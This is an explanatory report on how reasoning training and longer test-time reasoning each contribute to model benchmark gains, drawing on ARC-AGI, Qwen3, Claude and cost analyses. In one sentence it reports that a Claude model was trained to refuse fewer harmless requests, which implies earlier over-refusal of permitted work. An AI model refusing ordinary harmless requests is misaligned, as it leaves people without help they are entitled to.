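The evidence suggests that most of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from making models much more likely to produce solutions they could already produce, and that some training runs lose a few rare solutions. This is a weaker claim than the one Yue and colleagues made, because it doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning can add new solutions.

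### Choosing among saved answers in SELF-POT

Yang, Li and colleagues designed SELF-POT to measure coverage and selection separately. Its 350 tasks consist of 60 in mathematics, 100 in programming, 160 workflows in simulated apps and 30 in a command-line terminal. The five models tested are all lower-priced reasoning models, so the benchmark shows what extra attempts add to reasoning training, not whether they can replace it.

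In programming, each model wrote three programs per task and then acted as judge of its own work. The team kept the programs and tried other ways to choose among them:

| Method | Correct submissions out of 500 |
|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 419 |
| Model as judge | 376 |
| Model as judge, taking the first program if it makes no usable choice | 437 |
| Most public examples passed | 453 |
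| Perfect selection | 457 |

By the identity above, coverage was 457/500, or 91.4%. Selection by the judge produced correct submissions in 82% of those 457 cases. Selection using the public examples, the sample inputs and outputs supplied with each task, did so in 99% and cut the cost by 12% to 49%, depending on the model. Judging made the models look worse than a single attempt mainly because the models often failed to return a usable choice. A simple fallback rule recovered 61 submissions without further computation.

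Mathematics problems have no public examples. With the fallback rule, judging gave 186 correct answers out of 292 and a three-way vote gave 182, a difference that could be chance. Voting cost 12% to 21% less. The model Qwen3-Next-80B produced at least one correct answer on 38 of the 60 problems but submitted a correct answer on only 30, compared with 31 when it had a single attempt.

In mathematics, extra attempts didn't make the cheaper models a good substitute for a stronger one. The best of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rose from 46 to 52 correct out of 60 with three attempts and a judge, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 with one attempt per problem, at $0.103. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, which are about half as high, Flash would cost slightly less than Opus.

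On the workflow and terminal tasks, an agent's actions change its environment, so it can't just discard a failed attempt and start again. The team had models draft several plans, choose one and carry out only that one. Missing plans and malformed choices often stopped models before they could carry out a plan, causing failures on 117 of 160 workflows for GPT-OSS-120B and 159 of 160 for MiniMax M2.5. These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether comparing plans would help an agent that could complete the procedure. Revision did run, with a review after every two steps, but it reduced Flash's completed workflows from 78 to 55.

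## From Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet: dividing the gain between training and longer reasoning

Reasoning models use test-time compute mostly for a single longer chain of thought rather than for repeated attempts. To separate the effect of longer reasoning from that of training, a test needs the same model from before and after the training, and the trained model must also be able to answer briefly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet comes closest to meeting these conditions because it can run with or without extended thinking. Two analyses from 2025 use the same test results to compare it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One attributes the gain about equally to training and longer reasoning, while the other attributes 63% to 92% of it to longer reasoning.

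### An imperfect before-and-after pair

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes the mode as "the very same model" taking more time, so a gap between scores with and without it is good evidence of what longer reasoning adds.

The link between the older and newer models is weaker. Both analyses assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) partly supports this by calling the mode without extended thinking "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But according to the *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the newer model's training data includes web pages up to November 2024, the month after the older model came out. Anthropic also trained it to refuse fewer harmless requests. Both analyses would attribute any gain from such changes to reasoning training.

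DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 make a worse before-and-after pair, because DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an earlier version of R1. V3 may therefore already have had some of the benefit of reasoning training.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI measured the value of reasoning in units of pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. They asked how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The method has four steps:

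1. Collect benchmark scores and estimates of training compute for one family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve, f, that predicts a model's score from its compute.
3. Find the amount of compute, C*, at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide C* by C₀, the compute that went into the non-reasoning model.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain:

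compute-equivalent gain = C* / C₀, where f(C*) = the reasoning model's score

Suppose a benchmark's curve rises from 50% to 73% when compute increases tenfold. If reasoning training raises a model's score from 50% to 73%, the gain is equivalent to 10x compute. The curve is S-shaped and flattens near the top, so a rise from 95% to 98% would be equivalent to about 9x. A small error in a high score can therefore change the estimate a lot.

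On GPQA Diamond, o1's gain over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9x as much training compute. Estimates across benchmarks and model pairs ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central value of around 10x. Reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to training compute. But these estimates exclude the cost of running the model, and o1 reaches its score only by writing many more tokens for each question.

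Ho and Berg call their estimates highly uncertain. They had few models to fit, and some test questions may have leaked into training data. Some of the gains from one GPT model to the next also came from better pre-training methods rather than extra compute, so the curve overstates the effect of compute and understates the gain from reasoning.

To divide the gain, they measured the step from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 with thinking off, which they attributed to training, and then the further step from turning thinking on. The two steps were about equal. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so an even split of a 10x gain means two factors of about 3.2.

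Claude 3.7 still writes out steps when thinking is off. Its answers in that mode were two to three times as long as Claude 3.5's, and extended thinking multiplied their length by another 10 to 20. The half of the gain that Ho and Berg attribute to training therefore includes the effect of some longer reasoning. They mention this problem but don't correct for it.

### The same results at equal token counts

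Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), made that correction. Ord plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote, on a logarithmic axis, and found that they lay close to a straight line. The height of this line at Claude 3.5's token count is an estimate of what Claude 3.7 would score with answers as short as the older model's. The gap between that estimate and Claude 3.5's actual score is the contribution of training. The rest of the rise, along the line to the longest chains of thought, is the contribution of longer reasoning:

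| Benchmark | Training | Longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in MATH) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the contest) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The correction for length explains part of the disagreement with Ho and Berg. On MATH level 5, the 28 points came from chains of thought up to 30 times as long. On a straight line, each doubling of length would add

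28 × log 2 / log 30 ≈ 5.7 points

If Claude 3.7 with thinking off writes twice as much as Claude 3.5, it should score about 12 points higher, with only 6 of those points coming from training. Crediting all 12 to training would raise training's share of the gain from 18% to about 34%. The share also depends on the units used. Ho and Berg divide multiples of compute, while Ord divides percentage points.

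Ord's estimates depend on extending a straight line beyond the measured results, because even the shortest Claude 3.7 answers were longer than Claude 3.5's. Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the true relationship must bend somewhere. Ord accepts that this makes the 92% estimate for the mock AIME too high, but found that longer reasoning still contributed far more than training when he used any S-shaped curve instead.

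How much training contributed to the gain on GPQA Diamond is also uncertain. With 198 questions, the standard error of the difference between two mid-range scores is about 5 points if the scores are independent, so a 9-point difference is less than two standard errors. The 45-point difference on the mock AIME is much harder to explain by chance.

### The missing measurement

A full comparison would test both models with both short and long reasoning, which makes four combinations. The Claude data cover only three, because Claude 3.5 has no extended thinking mode. These invented scores show why the fourth matters:

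| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20% | not measured |
| Trained model | 30% | 70% |

The total gain is 50 points. Counting training first gives it 10 points (from 20% to 30%) and leaves 40 for longer reasoning. Counting longer reasoning first requires the missing score, and the answer depends heavily on what it is:

| Older model's score with long reasoning | Longer reasoning, counted first | Training, counted second |
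|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 points | 45 points |
| 60% | 40 points | 10 points |

If the missing score is 60%, the order makes no difference, because longer reasoning adds 40 points to either model. If it is 25%, longer reasoning adds 5 points to the older model and 40 to the trained one. The difference between these gains is called the interaction:

interaction = (70 − 30) − (25 − 20) = 35 points

Those 35 points appear only when the model has both the training and the longer reasoning, so no calculation can determine which of the two produced them. A formula can divide the points between the two, but the result would depend on the convention chosen.

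Ord counts the gain from training first, and this order matters most on the mock AIME. If long reasoning would not have helped Claude 3.5 at all, counting the gain from reasoning first would credit all 49 points to training.

The truth is probably in between. GPT-4o did better on AIME with repeated attempts, so older models can benefit from some kinds of extra test-time compute, at least when there is a way to pick out the right answer. But in the multiplication experiment by Setlur and colleagues, longer reasoning kept helping only after the team trained the model on solutions that included checks. This suggests that training and longer reasoning interact substantially, with training making the longer reasoning useful.

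Ord agrees that training taught the model to use long chains of thought productively. The 82%, 63% and 92% are therefore best read as the shares of the improvement that users must pay for with every question. They don't show that the model could have made most of the improvement without training.

### Comparing more training with more test-time compute

The Claude analyses cover a single step, from a model without reasoning training to one with it. In a second essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord asked what happens when a company then scales up reinforcement learning. His evidence comes mainly from the two plots in OpenAI's launch post for o1. The horizontal axes have no numbers, but Ord judged that each covers about a hundredfold increase in compute. Over that increase, AIME accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more test-time compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more training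 compute.

The training line is therefore about half as steep. If a score rises by s points for each tenfold increase in compute, a gain of g points requires

10^(g/s) times as much compute

Halving s doubles the exponent, which squares the multiple. By this rule, matching a threefold increase in test-time compute takes about 10 times as much reinforcement learning compute, and matching a hundredfold increase takes 10,000 times as much.

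The 10,000-fold estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the chart. If the figures of 33% and 66% are exact, a 60-point gain would need about 4,300 times as much training compute. Ord also cites a chart from the launch of o3, on which accuracy on another version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold. On that chart's trend, a 60-point gain would need about 7,400 times as much. The estimates are roughly the same size, but they don't support a more precise figure.

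Ord's check against GPT-5 is weaker. o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3. OpenAI hasn't published how much GPT-5 had, so the comparison can't confirm the rule.

The low return on reinforcement learning compute mattered little at first, because reinforcement learning was a small part of total training compute. In Ord's example, increasing it tenfold between o1 and o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pre-training. Once the two stages use equal compute, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by (1 + 10) / (1 + 1) = 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord expected the gains that need little extra total compute to end after perhaps one more tenfold increase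 beyond GPT-5. Models have kept improving quickly since then, but outsiders can't tell how much of that came from more reinforcement learning, better methods or more pre-training.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely through longer outputs, but disputes the figure of 10,000 and the claim that the extra costs will last. The figure is based on a few points on a chart with no numbers on one axis. The slope of the training line can also change with the training method. In one study of reinforcement learning, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used. If OpenAI could double the slope for o1, the training and test-time lines would be equally steep, and the 10,000 would fall to 100. The study used far less compute than o1, so it shows only that the slope isn't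 fixed.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given level of ability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. For example, in April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. The price may fall more slowly in real use than on benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

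The falling price helps someone who can wait a year for the same result more than it helps someone who always wants the best model available, since the hardest new tasks tend to need the longest reasoning. Ord's argument about costs is therefore strongest for the newest and hardest tasks.

### Thinking on and off in Qwen3

Alibaba's Qwen3 models also have both modes, and the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives results for many more kinds of task. These are some of the scores for the largest model:

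| Benchmark | Thinking off | Thinking on | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 24.7 | 81.5 | +56.8 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 40.1 | 85.7 | +45.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 37.7 | 80.3 | +42.6 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.3 | 70.7 | +35.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 62.9 | 71.1 | +8.2 |
| MMLU-Redux (general knowledge) | 89.2 | 92.7 | +3.5 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 68.0 | 70.8 | +2.8 |
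| IFEval (following instructions) | 83.2 | 83.4 | +0.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 96.1 | 95.6 | −0.5 |
| RULER (finding facts in long texts) | 95.0 | 92.2 | −2.8 |

The gain on AIME 2024 is very close to Ord's 45 points for longer reasoning on the mock AIME. The small gain in function calling also fits Claude 3.7's results on ToolComp, where thinking made almost no difference. The Qwen team suspects that reasoning interferes with looking up facts on RULER. The programming gain is harder to interpret because, with thinking on, the team also removed the prompt's instruction to return only the program.

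This comparison can't show what the training contributed, because Qwen3 with thinking off has already had reasoning training. For the larger models, the team first taught long reasoning and then trained the same model to answer directly. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that software turns thinking off by inserting an empty thinking section, after which the model has learned to answer directly.

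Some of the team's other results do show the effect of training on a model that already reasons at length. The largest Qwen3 model first learned to write long chains of thought from examples. Its AIME 2024 score then rose from 70.1% to 85.1% over 170 steps of reinforcement learning. As with R1-Zero, longer chains of thought may account for part of this gain.

For the 32-billion-parameter version with thinking on, later training, which added direct answers and then covered a wide range of tasks, raised the IFEval score from 73.0% to 85.0% but lowered the AIME 2024 score from 83.8% to 81.4%. A single figure for "the gain from training" can therefore hide improvements on some tasks and losses on others.

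### Token limits and small budgets

Testing both modes under the same token limit can mislead, because a low limit mostly measures whether the model finishes its response. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 1,319 school arithmetic problems with a limit on the whole response, including any thinking. At a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. With thinking on, 98.6% of the responses hit the limit, and the few that finished were all correct. The two modes drew level only at 2,048 tokens. Ord's comparison avoids this problem by using the number of tokens the models actually wrote.

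A small thinking budget can also hide most of the benefit. *Sanzaru* (2026) tests teams of models that share information to deal with a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with up to 4,096 thinking tokens and 59.7% with no cap. The 4,096-token cap matches the largest budget that HAL gave Claude. Compared with thinking off, teams with the cap ran out of time in fewer episodes (41, down from 75) but took a wrong action in slightly more (109, up from 97).

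Thinking can also add only a few points when a model already scores well. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), turning thinking on raised Qwen3-32B's exact-match score by only 1.5 points, from 96.1% to 97.6%, though this cut its errors by more than a third.

### Gains from each level of effort

Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) estimated in *GIM* how much each increase in reasoning effort improves performance on different types of task. Their benchmark has 820 new problems that combine several skills but need little specialist knowledge. One asks which building hosted a meeting described in a letter dated 1955. The letterhead has a ZIP code, which didn't exist until 1963, so the letter is probably a fake. The team tested 11 models at two or more levels of effort.

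Instead of comparing average scores, the team estimated an ability, θ, for each model at each level. Leaving out a correction for how lenient each judge is, the model is

log(score / (1 − score)) = a × (θ − b)

where b is a problem's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong from weak models. On a problem where a is 1 and the model scores 50%, raising θ by 0.4 would raise the score to about 60%. These are the average gains in θ for four types of task:

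| Type of task | Low to medium effort | Medium to high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Meeting constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Problems that depend on world knowledge also gained only 0.12 to 0.13 from medium to high effort. This fits Noam Brown's point that thinking longer helps with a Sudoku but not with recalling the capital of Bhutan. Not every model offers every effort level, so the columns may not cover exactly the same models, and small differences between columns mean little.

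The gains also varied between models. Claude 4.6 Opus gained 0.92 from low to high effort, about as much as the gap between two clearly different models on the leaderboard. GPT-5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 from high to extra-high, well within the margin of error. Google's Gemma 4 31B rose from −0.85 with thinking off to 0.17 at medium effort, more than any model gained from low to high.

When Patel and colleagues estimate ability, they treat an empty or cut-off response as missing rather than wrong. This matters at high effort, where such failures are more common. GPT-5.4 failed to return a usable response 2.3% of the time at extra-high effort. Its plain average was lower there than at high effort, but its estimated ability was higher. The ability estimate better shows what more reasoning can do, but a user who needs an answer every time also has to count the failures.

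Factual questions raise a related problem, because reasoning models leave fewer of them unanswered. In a comparison by Tu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and DeepSeek-R1 only 81. R1 was also more accurate on the questions that both answered (34.6% against 27.5%). But a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's chains of thought left 76 unanswered, compared with 2,492 for the ordinary version, and its accuracy on the questions both versions answered was almost the same (17.5% against 17.4%). A benchmark that counts only right answers would give that model a higher score for guessing more often.

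## ARC-AGI and later tests of general ability

Most of the large gains so far are on tasks that resemble those reasoning models are trained on. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed to test whether a system can work out a rule it has never seen. o1-preview did no better on it than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model.

Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver must then apply the rule to a new grid and draw the result. In an invented example, the first grid of each pair contains a blue outline, and the second contains the same outline filled in with yellow. Given a new outline of a different shape, most people would know to fill it in with yellow. Two people who tried a private set of the puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

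ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs contests based on the puzzles, tested OpenAI's new models within about a day of their release. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these scores:

| Model | 400 public puzzles | Semi-private puzzles | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 21.2% | 18% | 4.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | 0.3 minutes |
| o1-mini | 12.8% | 9.5% | 3.0 minutes |
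| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | 0.3 minutes |

On the public puzzles, o1-preview's lead over GPT-4o is 4.9 standard errors if the scores are independent, so it is almost certainly real. o1-mini's lead is 1.7 standard errors and could be due to chance. The semi-private set has only 100 puzzles, so the 4-point gap between o1-preview and Claude there is less than one standard error.

The post also gives total running times for the public set: 70 hours for o1, and 30 minutes for GPT-4o and Claude. These don't match the averages in the table. At those averages, 400 puzzles would take o1 28 hours at 4.2 minutes each, and the other two models 2 hours at 0.3 minutes each. Running several puzzles at once could explain the 30-minute total but not the 70-hour one. o1-preview took 14 times as long as Claude to reach the same score if the averages are right, or 140 times as long if the totals are.

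Non-reasoning models could do far better with a suitable scaffold. A program that captures a puzzle's rule must reproduce all of the puzzle's example pairs, so candidate programs can be tested against them. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per puzzle, kept those that passed this test and scored 43%. Jeremy Berman had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 programs per puzzle, basing new attempts on the best earlier ones. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), this raised Claude's semi-private score from 14% to 53.6%, almost three times o1-preview's.

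ARC Prize suggested that o1 did so much better in mathematics because it had learned reusable patterns of reasoning, which help less with puzzles that require a new pattern. This explanation fits the scores, but nobody outside OpenAI could compare the puzzles with o1's training data.

### o3's preview at two levels of compute

Three months later, OpenAI let ARC Prize test a preview of o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports these results on the 100 semi-private puzzles:

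| | Lower compute | Higher compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Total tokens | 33.5 million | 5.7 billion |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

The second run used about 172 times as much compute as the first and scored 11.8 points higher, a gain of about 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Both runs averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer chains of thought.

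The dollar figures depend on which price list is used. The table uses the price of a later model, o3-pro, which is $80 per million tokens. In June 2025, ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* had put the cheaper run at $200 per puzzle. The ratio between the two runs is more reliable than either price.

ARC Prize called the result a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks. However, OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI's public training set. They differ from the test puzzles but have the same format and may involve similar ideas. ARC Prize had no version without this training, so it couldn't measure how much the training had helped.

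The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model with less test-time compute and no direct training on ARC-AGI. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), it scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize warned that the 82% was probably too high, because the puzzles o3 finished first tended to be easier. By June, its official score at high effort was 60.8%.

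### Why unequal costs make a poor comparison

OpenAI plotted the o3 preview and o1 on a chart with a logarithmic axis for cost per puzzle. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord pointed out that none of the o3 results on the chart had the same cost as an o1 result. The cheaper o3 run used more than 10 times as much compute as o1 at low effort, and the more expensive run used more than 1,000 times as much, a gap that looks small on a logarithmic axis.

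Suppose an older model scores 30% at $1 per puzzle and a newer one scores 75% at $1,000. If the older model gained 15 points from each tenfold increase in spending, it would also reach 30 + 3 × 15 = 75% at $1,000, and the newer model's higher score would come entirely from the extra spending. If the older model levelled off at 40%, the newer one would be a large advance. Readers can't tell which is true from the two scores alone.

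Ord thought o3 was probably better than o1 at equal cost, but considered the chart weak evidence of how much better. He argued that developers should show a whole curve for each model, with some overlap in cost. A curve that rises more steeply or levels off at a higher score is a bigger advance than one that reaches the same scores for a constant fraction of the price.

He also tried to estimate how long it would take for the expensive o3 run's results to cost no more than a person's. At the prices he used, the run cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. If the cost of a given result fell fourfold each year, a thousandfold reduction would take about five years (4⁵ = 1,024).

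Costs came within a factor of four of Ord's figure for a person in far less time. The software developer Simon Willison quoted ARC Prize's announcement in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 390 times cheaper than the expensive o3 run a year earlier. But most of that saving comes from the choice of baseline. The expensive o3 run cost about 170 times as much as the cheaper one, which scored 75.7%, and scored only 12 points higher. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little under half as much as the cheaper run and scored 15 points more.

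ARC Prize now plots score against cost and connects each model's results at different effort levels, according to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. In ARC Prize's June 2025 results, o3 at high effort scored 60.8% for $0.50 per puzzle, while Claude Opus 4 scored 35.7% for $1.25, so o3 was both more accurate and cheaper. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 33.3% for less than $0.04. Neither it nor o3 is simply the better choice, because o3 was more accurate but cost 13 times as much.

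### Three versions in two years

ARC-AGI-2, launched in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules harder to work out. People could still solve every puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 followed a year later and replaced the grid pairs with small games. The system is given a grid and a list of permitted actions, but not the rules or the goal, so it has to experiment. Chollet (2026) reported that people could complete all the games and that the leading models scored below 1%.

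This table combines the results above with ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 18% | | |
| April 2025 | o3, medium effort | 53% | 2.9% | |
| June 2025 | Claude Opus 4, with thinking | 35.7% | 8.6% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

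In June 2025 the highest score on ARC-AGI-2 was 8.6%, and ARC Prize called the benchmark "completely unsolved". Thirteen months later, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. ARC-AGI-1 can no longer separate the best models. Ten of them scored exactly 98.5%, which suggests that the last puzzle or two may be faulty or ambiguous.

Small purpose-built systems have also caught up. The top entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. Yi-Chia Chen's winning system in 2026 scored 91.25% without an internet connection, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). A model with only 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). That is well above o3's best score, though a model of that size could not do most of what o3 can. A good score on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore evidence of skill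 at that test, which a system can acquire without many other abilities.

The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 7.8% to 99.95% in two months came partly from a change of scaffold. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs to finish each level compared with first-time human players. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Its review of 160 attempts found that models sometimes understood what a single action did but misunderstood the game as a whole, and sometimes dropped a correct idea or kept a wrong one.

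ARC Prize's standard scaffold kept only a model's own notes from one move to the next. According to The Decoder, it discarded GPT-5.6's chain of thought after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's score tripled, with no change to the model, when the company kept the reasoning and summarised older material as the conversation grew. ARC Prize replied that it was fairer to compare models on a common set-up, without special settings for each company.

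A developer's own scaffold is closer than the standard one to what its customers use, and ARC Prize now reports results with both. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning. On the standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 to 62.7% for GPT-6, still a large gain in two months.

The scaffold also changed what reasoning effort was worth. With the standard one, GPT-6 Astra rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the other, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including no reasoning at all. And the choice of scaffold affects which company is ahead:

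| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect. Its scaffold has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 scored 95.35% this way, compared with 13.33% in ordinary testing. The team reran low-scoring games at higher effort and kept the better result, which raised the score but can't account for most of the 82-point gap.

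### Gains across many benchmarks

Besides ARC-AGI, another approach to measuring general ability is to count how many of a wide range of tests show improvement. In 2025, Epoch AI paired reasoning models with similar non-reasoning ones and compared their average scores on every benchmark in its collection. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others showed a gain of more than 5 points.

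Reasoning models showed little or no gain on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. Ho and Berg suggested two reasons: developers can easily reward a right answer in mathematics but not a good story, and locating a photograph depends heavily on what the model can see. Neither explanation fits every case. Reasoning models did better on VPCT, another test with images, and several beat GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests open-ended creative answers.

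The 10% is a share of benchmarks, not of human tasks. Benchmark builders prefer questions with clear answers because they are easy to mark, and reasoning training works best on such questions for the same reason. Collections of benchmarks therefore contain too many of the tasks on which reasoning models gain most, and adding more benchmarks of that kind doesn't correct the bias. Epoch AI acknowledged this but still expected some benefit across a fairly wide range of tasks.

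A high ARC-AGI score can reflect a narrow skill. In ARC Prize's table, a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October 2026, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The first two tests require a model to find the rule in a finished set of examples, while the third requires it to discover rules by experiment. Skill at the first task didn't automatically carry over to the second, though a better scaffold might raise the model's ARC-AGI-3 score.

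### Paid work and easy questions

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., *Remote Labor Index*, October 2025) comes closer to testing economic usefulness. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

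A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is strong evidence that the gains have spread well beyond contest problems. But models were already close to perfect on AIME in October 2025, so they succeeded at mathematics long before they succeeded at this kind of work. The newer puzzles don't predict success at it well either. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 but still fell short of the professional on about four projects in five.

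*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models fail on easy questions. The top five models scored about 97% on single attempts and averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. Four independent successes, each with a 97% chance, would have a combined chance of 0.97⁴, or 89%. That is close to 86%, as one would expect if the remaining failures were scattered across the exam instead of concentrated in a few topics.

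Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. A longer chain of thought can correct a mistake in logic, but it can't recover a detail the model misread in the image. This supports Ho and Berg's second explanation for the flat results on photographs and shows that the limitation remained a year later.

### What the 2024 scores could justify

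A claim of general ability covers tasks that nobody has tried yet. To support it, a model would need to do well on varied new tasks, including some that are hard to mark and some that its developers had no reason to train it for. The results should hold up over repeated attempts, and testers should report the cost of each attempt. ARC Prize sets a stricter standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which requires a system to be able to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not count even GPT-6 Astra as AGI by that standard, because the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

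The evidence for o1 in September 2024 fell far short of this. It came mainly from questions with checkable answers, and o1-preview had no clear lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on unfamiliar puzzles. Those results justified saying that o1 was much better at a certain kind of problem. They also gave some reason to expect wider gains, but didn't establish that o1 had already made them.

Later models were far more general, so the optimists may have been right about where the technology was going, but this doesn't confirm that they read o1's scores correctly. The systems that scored well in 2026 differ from o1 in their pre-training, their reasoning training and usually their scaffolds, and many may have practised on puzzles like ARC-AGI's. Their success can't show which of these changes mattered, or that o1 already had an ability that the early tests didn't detect.

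Confident pessimistic predictions have been no more reliable. In June 2025 ARC Prize took the uniformly poor scores on ARC-AGI-2 as a strong sign that all the leading reasoning systems shared limitations, and concluded that AGI still needed new ideas. Developers publish little about their methods, so they may have found some, but nothing in the low scores suggested that they would be gone in about a year. ARC Prize also expected models to keep needing more actions than people in unfamiliar games, even when they could finish them, but GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the typical person on 96% of levels.

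Running o1-preview on the newer benchmarks, with a modern scaffold and several levels of spending, would test the 2024 inference directly. Outside researchers can't do that because OpenAI has withdrawn the model.
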